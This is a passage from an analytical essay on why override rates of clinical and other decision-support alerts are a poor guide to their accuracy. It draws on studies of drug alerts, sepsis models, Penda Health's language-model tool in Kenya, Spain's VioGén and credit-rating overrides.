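Rheumatologists overrode the warning about fourteen times as often as emergency physicians did, although the genetic test result is equally true in every department. If anything, the warning should matter more in rheumatology, where patients often take these drugs for years, than in an emergency department that prescribes a few days' supply.

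Much of the difference probably comes from whether the patient was already taking one of the drugs. Doctors overrode 60% of alerts for patients with an earlier prescription and only 4% for patients without one. Choosing another painkiller for a new patient is easier than stopping one that a patient has relied on for a year. Some of those overrides may be sound, but a patient's past tolerance of the drugs is a weak reason to override this alert, as it was for kidney alerts, because the risk grows with long use at high doses. A clinic with many renewals would have a higher override rate for this alert than a clinic with many new patients, even if the rule were equally accurate in both.

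Individuals differ at least as much as departments. For the single depression alert in Los Angeles, the typical doctor responded 35% of the time, but a quarter of doctors responded to 7% or fewer and another quarter to 72% or more. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts. Both groups still overrode nearly everything, with acceptance rates of 0.9% for nurse practitioners and 0.2% for doctors. Neither study shows who was right. The nurse practitioners may have caught more real problems or accepted more false alarms.

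### Time on shift

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* trial of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, in one of two parallel units of a busy emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would therefore have about a 21% chance four hours later.

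Yesil attributes the drop in use late in a shift to exhaustion. Doctors may also be busier then, or may be finishing with patients they already understand, and either would lower the odds of opening the tool. They also used the tool selectively, and their odds of opening it were nearly three times as high for radiology consultations.

A hospital that counts non-response as an override would see its override rate rise steeply over those four weeks, and would be wrong to blame the model. If the sampled outputs were typical, nearly all the advice that doctors did not act on was sound.

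The effect of time is smaller for ordinary alerts. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.8 million primary care alerts at a New York health system. Clinicians were 2.8% less likely to act on an alert with each passing hour of the working day, which compounds to about a fifth over eight hours.

### The patient's race, sex and type of visit

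Viswanadham and colleagues tested whether clinicians respond differently to alerts depending on the patient's race and sex. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of alerts overall. In the raw comparison, they were about 2% less likely to act for Black patients than for white patients, and more likely to act for Asian and Hispanic patients. Once the researchers compared responses to the same alert and accounted for the clinician, no racial difference was statistically significant. The groups had received different mixes of alerts. Black patients, for example, received relatively more about chronic disease and fewer about medication.

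Clinicians were about 6% less likely to act on alerts for women, and the researchers estimate a gap of about the same size when the type of alert is held constant. This estimate deserves little weight alone because the model behind it also produced an odds ratio of roughly 10^28 for another effect. Murad and colleagues provide some support, finding that doctors in Los Angeles had 9% higher odds of responding to the depression alert for men than for women. The type of visit had a much larger effect, with clinicians in New York 28% less likely to act during follow-up visits than during preventive ones.

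Neither study checked whether the alerts were valid, so a lower response rate for women could mean that clinicians ignored valid alerts or that women received more irrelevant ones. An organisation comparing override rates between patient groups needs to compare the same alerts first, then review charts.

Severity is the only patient characteristic that seems to separate good alerts from poor ones. In Los Angeles, the odds that a doctor responded to an alert rose by 5% with each point on the patient's depression questionnaire, or by about 60% over ten points. The doctors were using some judgment, even though they ignored most of the alerts.

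### Making overrides harder

Designers can change an override rate by changing how much effort an override takes. The Educated Patient's *Interruptive alerts boost suicide risk screenings by over 10x study finds* describes a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt. A model estimated patients' risk of suicide, and doctors saw its warnings either as a pop-up or as a less obtrusive notice. Pop-ups led to more than ten times as much screening. Both groups used the same model, so its accuracy can't explain the difference.

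Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran the strongest test of an alert that is very hard to override, at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. The alert warned against prescribing warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. In Penn Medicine's account of the trial, Strom calls this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter." The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist called the clinician about the order, as was usual at the hospitals. In the other group, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

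Clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after 128 of 148 alerts (86.5%) in the control group and 83 of 194 (42.8%) in the blocked group. Randomisation makes it unlikely that one group's alerts were much more accurate than the other's, so the extra effort alone roughly halved the override rate.

The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because the block had delayed necessary treatment for four patients, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two warfarin. None came to harm. Some patients need both drugs, including some people with HIV, and the hospitals still gave the combination to about 300 patients a year. The block therefore reduced justified overrides as well as careless ones. Following an alert helps patients only if the alert is right. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that most alerts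 improved prescribing, but it also cites a case in which surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery.

*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) analysed a year of alerts at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. When a doctor there orders two drugs whose official labelling warns against the combination, the software cancels the order unless the doctor contacts a hospital pharmacist, obtains a password that changes daily and enters a reason. The log contained 1,449 alerts, but doctors often cancelled an order and then entered it again, either because they had misunderstood the system or because they wanted time to think. Merging repeats for the same doctor, patient and drugs left 170 alerts, of which doctors overrode 111 (65.3%).

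Inattention does not explain the overrides, because these doctors could not have missed the warning. Their reasons are mostly unknown, since nearly all entered "others". Nasuhara and colleagues found no recorded harm from the combinations, with follow-up of up to 28 months. That is reassuring but limited, because no events in 111 cases is compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 2.7%.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the 59 cancelled orders doctors would have dropped anyway. Doctors seem to have given up on some harmless combinations. They cancelled 10 of 17 orders that paired an iron supplement with albumin tannate, a diarrhoea medicine, a pairing the researchers class as low-risk, but only 8 of 43 orders for a common pairing of two types of cholesterol drug. The effort of overriding an alert seems to have deterred doctors most when the prescription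 was least important, which would lower overrides of invalid alerts too.

Requiring a password to override an alert does not always lower the override rate much. Doctors at the Belgian hospital overrode 88.2% of very severe alerts even though they had to enter a password, which they could do without leaving the screen or speaking to anyone.

### Accepting wrong advice

An override rate can be low because overriding takes effort, because managers discourage it, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

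In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and asked them to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other received recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output, and were free to reject its advice. The average score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The second score would have been much lower if the doctors had followed every error, but the wrong advice led some of them to diagnoses they would probably have avoided otherwise.

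A hospital that replaced senior radiologists with junior ones could see fewer overrides of the same AI system, because the junior radiologists would miss more of its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 images. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

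### Spain's VioGén

Spanish police have used a risk tool called VioGén since 2007 to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level, traditionally from negligible to extreme. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the software's level in about 95% of cases. The interior ministry had not given Eticas access to the system's data, so the audit relied on public information and interviews, including with women who had been through the process.

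An override rate of 5% may not mean that VioGén was right 95% of the time. *The New York Times* reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed (*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her.*, 2024). Of those women, 55 had a risk level of negligible or low.

Those deaths show that officers' agreement did not make the scores safe, but the scores could still have been useful. Most women receive one of the lower levels. If 85% did, for example, and that group accounted for 55 of 98 killings, a woman at a higher level would have been more than four times as likely to be killed than a woman at a lower one. Police protection probably prevents some deaths at the higher levels, so the real difference in danger could be larger.

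The 95% is also weak evidence because the officer's answers determine the software's score. An officer who is worried about a woman may answer a doubtful question in a way that raises her level, without recording an override. An officer who thinks the level is too high cannot lower it, so the rate omits that disagreement too.

In 2025 Spain introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, and abolished the "negligible" risk level, making "low" the lowest. Officers no longer need to raise cases from negligible to low, so the override rate could fall even if the software predicts violence no better than before.

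### When agreement is earned

A model may have a low override rate because its advice is good. Intensive-care staff in Boston overrode only 2.3% of alerts about unsuitable drugs for older patients, probably because the alerts were good. A low override rate should count against a model only if there is evidence that users would also have accepted its mistakes.

Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 50. In the first, the model is wrong 40 times, and staff override 36 of the wrong recommendations and 14 of the right ones. In the second, the model is wrong 300 times, and staff override 15 of the wrong recommendations and 35 of the right ones. Both offices have an override rate of 5%, but staff in the second are just as likely to override a right recommendation as a wrong one.

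Reviewers could quickly tell the offices apart by checking the recommendations each one accepted. The first office accepted four wrong recommendations out of 950, and the second accepted 285. In a random sample of 100 accepted recommendations from each office, reviewers would expect about 30 errors from the second and probably none from the first.

An organisation can also ask staff to record their own judgment before they see the model's. If officers using VioGén independently chose the same level as the software in 95% of cases, their agreement would reflect their own judgment, although they and the software could still share a mistaken view of what makes a man dangerous. If they chose the same level in 70% of cases and then switched to the software's level in most of the others, much of the 95% agreement would be deference. Deferring might still be justified if the software was usually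 right when they disagreed, so the cases where officers changed their minds are the most important to check against what happened later.

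## Overrides of machine-learning and language-model alerts

Override rates are no better a guide to the accuracy of machine-learning systems and language models than to that of fixed medication rules, because users of all these systems ignore some good advice and accept some bad advice. In some ways they are a worse guide, because it is often unclear what counts as a valid alert or an override. When a fixed rule triggers an alert, a reviewer can check the triggering condition against the patient's chart. A machine-learning risk score is harder to check because it may come with no explanation. If a language model makes five suggestions and the doctor takes two, it is unclear whether to count that as an override.

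### Alerts about unusual prescriptions

MedAware, a commercial system, learns from past records which prescriptions are normal for which patients. *Better medicine through machine learning* explains that it raises an alert when a new prescription is very unlikely for a patient with those characteristics. Nobody has to write a rule for each danger. But an unusual prescription may be correct, and a mistake that a hospital's doctors make often enough will look normal to the system.

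Gordon Schiff and colleagues checked MedAware's alerts against patients' charts in Boston. They found three-quarters of the alerts valid and three-quarters of those clinically useful, or about 56% of all alerts. *Machine learning for medication error detection* lists the study as a retrospective validation, so no doctor was responding to the alerts. The researchers could measure validity without any overrides.

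*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes another study at two Boston medical centres, where MedAware generated 10,668 alerts. In a random sample, 92% were accurate according to the structured data in the record, such as diagnosis codes and laboratory values, but only 79.7% were clinically valid. About one alert in eight therefore matched the data but was not clinically valid. The hospitals' existing software would not have produced 68.2% of the alerts, so those problems could not have appeared in its override log.

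Segal and colleagues studied MedAware in live use at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. They judged 85% of alerts clinically valid, but only 43% led to a change in orders. If a hospital counted every alert that did not change an order as an override, its override rate would be 57%, although only 15% of the alerts were invalid. At least 42 of every 100 alerts would be both valid and overridden. Doctors were still far more responsive to MedAware than to Sheba's older, rule-based software. *Partnerships to advance patient safety* reports that MedAware produced almost 100 times fewer alerts, and that these were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. That comparison does not show how many errors each system missed.

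### Warnings about what may happen

A model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, estimates the chance that a patient will develop it. A 20% estimate is accurate if about 20 of every 100 patients who receive it develop sepsis. Reviewers cannot judge this from one patient's chart, and a warning was not necessarily wrong if the patient stayed well.

The override rate also depends on how high the risk must be before a warning appears. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into groups by risk, and doctors would act on half of the warnings about the highest-risk group and a fifth of those about the middle group.

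| Estimated risk | Patients | Develop sepsis | Warnings doctors would act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30% | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| 10% to 30% | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| Below 10% | 800 | 16 | No warning |

With a threshold of 30%, the model produces 50 warnings and doctors override half of them. With a threshold of 10%, it produces 200 warnings and doctors override 73%. The model's predictions and the doctors' habits are the same in both cases. The override rate is higher at the lower threshold, but the warnings cover 50 of the 66 patients who develop sepsis, compared with 20 at the higher threshold.

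Treatment makes these warnings even harder to check, because it can prevent the event that the model predicted. Suppose 40 of 100 warnings are for patients who will develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors act on 50 warnings, including 30 of the 40 correct ones, and prevent sepsis in 24 of those 30 patients.

| Doctor's response | Warnings | Would develop sepsis untreated | Actually develop sepsis |
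|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on | 50 | 30 (60%) | 6 (12%) |
| Overridden | 50 | 10 (20%) | 10 (20%) |

The warnings the doctors acted on were three times as likely to be correct as the ones they overrode, but sepsis was more common after the overridden warnings. An analyst who compared only the final outcomes would mistakenly conclude that the doctors had picked the wrong patients and that 16% of the warnings were correct, when 40% were.

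A doctor who responds to a false sepsis alarm by ordering a blood culture and a course of antibiotics can also make the alarm look correct, because some research definitions of sepsis require both.

### Two sepsis systems

*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system and its effects on sepsis treatment timing* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports how clinicians responded to TREWS alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. The override rate is therefore 62% of evaluated alerts, or about 66% of all alerts if unanswered ones count as overrides.

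TREWS raised an alert for 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases that the researchers later identified. Clinicians dismissed some of these correct alerts, responded late to others and never responded to the rest of those they didn't promptly confirm. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than those whose alerts weren't confirmed in that time, after adjustment for how ill they were. Clinicians may have confirmed the most obvious cases, which they would have treated quickly anyway, so the alert may not have caused all of that difference.

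The first version of the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, performed much worse. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the threshold they examined, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays, and the patient had sepsis in 843 of those stays (12%). A doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time. The model also missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

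A sepsis alert can also be correct but come too late to be useful. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that Epic's model performed close to chance when counting only predictions made before clinicians had recognised the illness. A doctor who has already ordered antibiotics has good reason to dismiss a sepsis warning. This fits complaints from clinicians in Boston that they rarely learned anything new from such warnings. Epic has since redesigned the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, so these results do not describe later versions.

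### Penda Health's first AI Consult

Some of the most detailed evidence on language models comes from Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda gave the officers AI Consult, a tool that sends a patient's notes, without identifying details, to one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. In the first version, clinicians clicked a button to ask for feedback.

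*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of 100 random cases by Penda's quality team. The team gave 64 outputs the top score of 5, 21 a score of 4 and 14 a neutral 3. The remaining case had too little documentation to judge. The team rated no output unsafe, but found many cases where clinicians had not followed correct, practical advice.

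*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and less reassuring review, in which a panel of physicians read 1,469 cases from July to September 2024. The panel found that 99% of outputs agreed with local guidelines, but 115 (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. If that rate had applied to the 99 outputs scored in Penda's audit, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably used different standards. The panel rated only 37 of the 115 as major concerns, and an audit of 99 outputs would have about a 1 in 12 chance of missing problems that rare.

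Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58%), but the review reports that they followed only 22% of the advice that could have made care safer. In the earlier formula, this means they overrode about 78% of beneficial advice (*a*) and 42% of harmful advice (*b*). With those values, the override rate would fall as the share of harmful advice rose, so a manager who took a falling rate as a sign of better advice would be wrong.

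Clinicians did not necessarily find harmful advice more persuasive. The researchers re-examined the cases rated as major concerns and found that in most, the model had failed to correct an error, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could "follow" such advice by continuing as planned, whereas beneficial advice usually required them to change a plan, perhaps one they had already explained to the patient.

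Clinicians' ratings did not reflect this. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up. Yet in the physicians' review, which covered part of the same period, clinicians changed nothing in response to 62% of consultations with the tool. They either approved of advice they did not use or rarely rated advice they disliked.

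Interviews with staff suggest several reasons why clinicians ignored the tool. Some used it only for difficult cases. Others complained that it recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya or tests their clinics did not usually do. It also mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. The physicians' review found similar errors. The model read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and flagged an oxygen level that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Such errors were uncommon, but the researchers think they led clinicians to distrust the tool's good advice too.

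### Red, yellow and green

Penda redesigned AI Consult in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for help. The software sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever a clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may click or ignore. Red triggers a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged.

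Penda's staff set the threshold for red alerts in words rather than as a number, by describing each colour in the model's instructions and giving examples. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often, so staff made the instructions more lenient. They also fixed a fault that caused a new red alert to appear when a user acknowledged an earlier one. Either problem would have changed the override rate even if the underlying model had stayed the same.

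Counting overrides was also difficult, because the model checks a visit several times and the clinician may revise the notes after each response. Penda therefore tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last response was red for at least one part of the visit. If the clinician fixed the problem, the next response would usually be yellow or green.

This measure is based on the final notes, so it does not rely on a doctor's first click. But Korom and colleagues point out that a high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them or decided not to act on them. The rate also depends on the model's ratings. A clinician can clear a red alert by adding an examination that the notes had left out, or fail to clear one because the model is wrong. One clinician complained of receiving red alerts for prescribing injections, even after documenting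 that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

Penda had a comparison group, which most hospitals lack. It randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool and ran it silently for the rest, recording the colours they would have seen. At first, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the alerts were making almost no difference. A manager with data only from clinicians who saw the alerts might have thought that the alerts were resolving problems in most visits.

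### How Penda raised uptake

Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good and decided to change how clinicians used them. It cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so staff coached them to write during the visit. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and shared cases where an alert had helped. Managers told clinicians their left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who used the tool well.

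By the end of the study in April 2025, the left-in-red rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The share of visits that drew a red response on the model's first check also fell, from 45% to 35%. That change alone would have cut the left-in-red rate to roughly 29%, even if clinicians had resolved red alerts no more often than before. About half of the improvement therefore seems to have come from clinicians avoiding red alerts rather than accepting more of them, which Korom and colleagues interpret as learning.

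The average also hides the fact that coaching did not work equally well for everyone. The best tenth of clinicians cut their left-in-red rate from 20% or less to zero, but among clinicians with the highest rates, it began to rise again towards the end.

### What happened to error rates

The study covered 39,849 visits. The notes from a random sample of 5,666 were rated by 108 independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had used AI Consult. During the main period, after coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing investigations, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without it. Treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it, and diagnostic errors in about 29% and 35%. In the first month, when clinicians were mostly leaving red alerts unresolved, the reduction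 in treatment errors was only 4.3% and could have been due to chance.

The physicians' ratings are also a test of the alerts. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in each part of the visit, by the colour of the model's last response.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
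| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The physicians found a treatment error in about two-thirds of the visits with an unresolved red alert about treatment, and in a third of the visits with a green result for treatment. Alerts about investigations were almost useless for finding errors. These figures include visits in the comparison group, where clinicians never saw the colours, and the error that a physician found may have differed from the one the model flagged.

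The physicians often disagreed with each other (kappas between 0.22 and 0.29). A bigger concern is that they judged only written notes. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where better care and better documentation are hardest to tell apart. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. After about a week, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance.

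Two deaths show that an unheeded alert is not always an override, because the clinician may not have seen it. A young adult with chest pain died after the model had produced several red alerts, but the clinician was in the comparison group and was not shown them. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in the group that was meant to see alerts, after red alerts had recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. That happened in the first month, when the alerts did not appear reliably, and Penda could not determine whether the clinician had seen them.

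### The randomised trial

Researchers outside Penda then led a larger trial of patient outcomes at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the redesigned tool, and the analysis covered 9,347 patients. Clinicians had no added incentives to follow the tool's advice.

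Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that accompanied red alerts. They rated 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The same advice therefore had an override rate of 23% if an override means rejecting all of it, or 81% if it means departing from any of it.

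The panel judged only 284 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions to be justified. Even if all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully were unjustified, at least 521 of the other 805 must have been unjustified too. Since only 82 outputs were neutral or worse, clinicians must have completely rejected safe and appropriate advice at least 150 times. Advice can be safe and appropriate without being important, so these were not necessarily 150 ignored valid alerts. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report on the trial, quotes Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are seldom wrong.

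Njeri also describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted Njeri to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect.

The panel reviewed 2,000 sets of notes and rated care better in the AI group. The odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But the trial did not show that patients benefited. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and death. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The 23% decrease in the NPR report is this adjusted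 figure, since the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, an optimistic target for a tool whose advice clinicians could ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result does not show whether patients would have done better if clinicians had followed more of the advice, or whether most would have recovered regardless of what the clinician wrote.

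Reviewers could judge the advice more reliably if they did not have to depend on the clinician's notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at two Nigerian clinics designed to remove that dependence. Health workers wrote a care plan before seeing a language model's feedback and could then revise it. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions. Because each health worker's first plan is on record, the design can distinguish workers who already agreed with the model from those who deferred to it.

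### Overrides as expert preferences

In April 2026, Singh and colleagues proposed using overrides to train clinical AI. Developers already train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They argue that overrides could provide better data because an expert has rejected the system's recommendation, chosen an alternative for a real patient, and may later learn how the patient fared. A modified recommendation is even more informative, since a small change suggests that the original was nearly right and shows how to improve it.

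They sort overrides into five types by cause. The clinician may know something that is not in the record, disagree with the system's judgment, lack time or staff, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry out the recommendation. Only disagreements with the system's judgment should directly train the system to treat its recommendation as poor. Clinicians don't label their overrides by type, so the system has to infer the type from patterns in their behaviour.

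To limit the influence of less skilled clinicians, Singh and colleagues give each one a capability score, κ, between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative *a* to the recommendation *r* is:

P(a preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(a) − R(r)]), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

*R* is the value of each action for that patient under the organisation's payment arrangements, and σ converts any number into a probability. With a larger β, the clinician's choice is a more reliable sign of which action is better and has more weight in training.

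Singh and colleagues illustrate this with 50 clinicians who see a correct recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. Thirty-five have low capability (κ = 0.2) and override it, while the other 15 accept it. A system that counted everyone equally would learn to stop making the recommendation, an error they call suppression bias. Their weighting is meant to prevent this, but its success depends on β₀ and β₁. If the 15 skilled clinicians have a κ of 0.9 and each decision counts as β votes, the skilled group outweighs the others only if β₁ is more than about three times β₀.

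The capability scores are also circular, because the system estimates a clinician's capability from how well its current model of good care predicts that clinician's decisions. A clinician who correctly rejects a mistaken recommendation could therefore receive a low score, while one who accepts nearly everything could receive a high one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and propose checking the trained system against patients' outcomes. They also warn that if skilled clinicians share a bad habit, the weighting will amplify it. They have not yet published data testing the method.

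In another example, experienced doctors override a recommendation 15% of the time, and Singh and colleagues conclude that it is correct for about 85% of the patients for whom it appears. This treats an expert's decision to override or accept the recommendation as proof of whether it was correct.

The argument also assumes that a clinician who overrides a recommendation has reviewed it and weighed it against what they know about the patient. None of the five types covers a clinician who never read the recommendation. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which Sivaraman and colleagues watched intensive-care clinicians respond to AI advice on sepsis and identified four patterns: ignore, rely, consider and negotiate. Only the last two clearly involve weighing the advice.

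Penda's data suggest that overriding alerts without carefully considering them can be common. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts ended almost as many visits with the alert still red as clinicians who could not. The two groups should have differed more if most of those who saw the alerts had been carefully weighing good advice. The rate of visits left red by clinicians who saw the alerts then halved within weeks, after coaching, faster responses and comparisons with colleagues. A system trained on the first month's overrides would have learned to withhold many of the alerts that clinicians later acted on.

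The assumption is safer when the clinician has left evidence of thought, such as a specific reason that reviewers can check against the chart. A partial change is weaker evidence, because the clinician may have planned it anyway. A silent comparison group like Penda's can show how often clinicians make the recommended change without seeing the recommendation.

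## Overrides checked against later outcomes in lending, courts and child welfare

Most of the medical evidence depends on reviewers' opinions about whether an alert or an override was right. In lending, bail and child welfare, later events can partly show whether a decision was right. A company defaults on its loans or survives the year, and a defendant released before trial returns to court or fails to appear. Researchers can use these outcomes to compare people's decisions with those a model would have made. But when a lender refuses a loan or a judge detains a defendant, no one can see what would have happened otherwise.

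### A limit for overrides of credit ratings

Banks often rate corporate borrowers in three steps. A statistical model turns financial ratios and credit officers' assessments into a score, the bank converts the score into a proposed grade, and a credit expert either confirms the grade or overrides it with a different one and records a reason. Most banks monitor the override rate and act if it passes a set limit. In *Bounds for rating override rates*, Tasche (2012) asks whether that limit should be 10% or 40%, and proposes calculating it from how well the model separates borrowers who default from those who don't.

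One loan's outcome cannot show whether an override was right. Tasche points out that if experts raise a company from a very poor grade to the best one and it defaults immediately, they may just have been unlucky. The proposal therefore concerns a bank's ratings as a whole. If experts override only wrong ratings, their override rate cannot exceed the share of ratings that are wrong. In the earlier formula, this means assuming that users never override a valid output (*a* = 0).

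To estimate the share of wrong ratings, Tasche merges the model's grades into two groups, treating "safe" as a prediction that the borrower will survive the year and "risky" as a prediction of default. A grade counts as risky if defaulters are more likely than survivors to receive it. With a default rate of 1%, this rule gives a missed default 99 times as much weight as a false warning. Tasche proposes the "natural error rate", the share of all borrowers in the wrong group, as the upper limit for the override rate.

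The limit depends on the model's accuracy ratio. Suppose a bank picks one defaulter and one survivor at random. The accuracy ratio (AR) is the probability that the defaulter has the worse score, minus the probability that the survivor does. It is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. If the scores of defaulters and survivors follow two bell curves of equal width, which Tasche calls the binormal case, then:

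natural error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹((AR + 1) / 2) / √2)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The formula works because both quantities depend only on the distance between the two curves. The further apart the curves are, the more often the model ranks a pair correctly and the fewer borrowers fall on the wrong side of the midpoint.

For an accuracy ratio of 0.5, (AR + 1) / 2 is 0.75, and Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674. Dividing by √2 gives 0.477, and Φ(−0.477) is 31.7%. Tasche also calculated the limit for a less tidy model with 17 grades and got similar results.

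| Accuracy ratio | Limit from the formula | 17 grades, 1% default | 17 grades, 10% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.7% | 31.9% | 29.1% |
| 0.8 | 18.2% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| 0.9 | 12.2% | 11.8% | 13.1% |

An override rate above the limit shows that there is a problem but does not identify it. The experts may be changing correct ratings, or the model may separate borrowers less well than the bank believed. A rate below the limit does not show whether either problem exists. With an accuracy ratio of 0.8, an override rate of 10% could come from experts who catch more than half of the errors, or from experts who change one rating in ten at random.

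Even a high override rate is a reliable warning only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the model is correctly calibrated, so that about 2% of borrowers given a 2% risk of default do default. If a recession makes every company riskier, experts may rightly downgrade many of them and exceed the limit, even though the model still ranks companies well. The bank should then recalibrate the model. The second assumption is that experts override only fundamental errors, where the model has put a safe borrower in a risky grade or the reverse. Experts who often move companies by a single grade could exceed the limit without disagreeing with the model about anything important.

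The limit is also loose, so a bank could be well below it and still have far too many overrides. Suppose a bank lends to 10,000 companies, of which 1% default, and its model has an accuracy ratio of 0.8. The formula implies that the model puts about 18 of the 100 companies that default in the safe group and about 1,800 of the 9,900 that survive in the risky group. Nearly all the cases counted as errors are therefore companies that looked risky and survived. But about 96% of the risky group survives, and a company with a 4% chance of default was not wrongly rated just because it stayed solvent. Tasche accepts that experts cannot identify most of these companies in advance, so the natural error rate is a ceiling, not a target.

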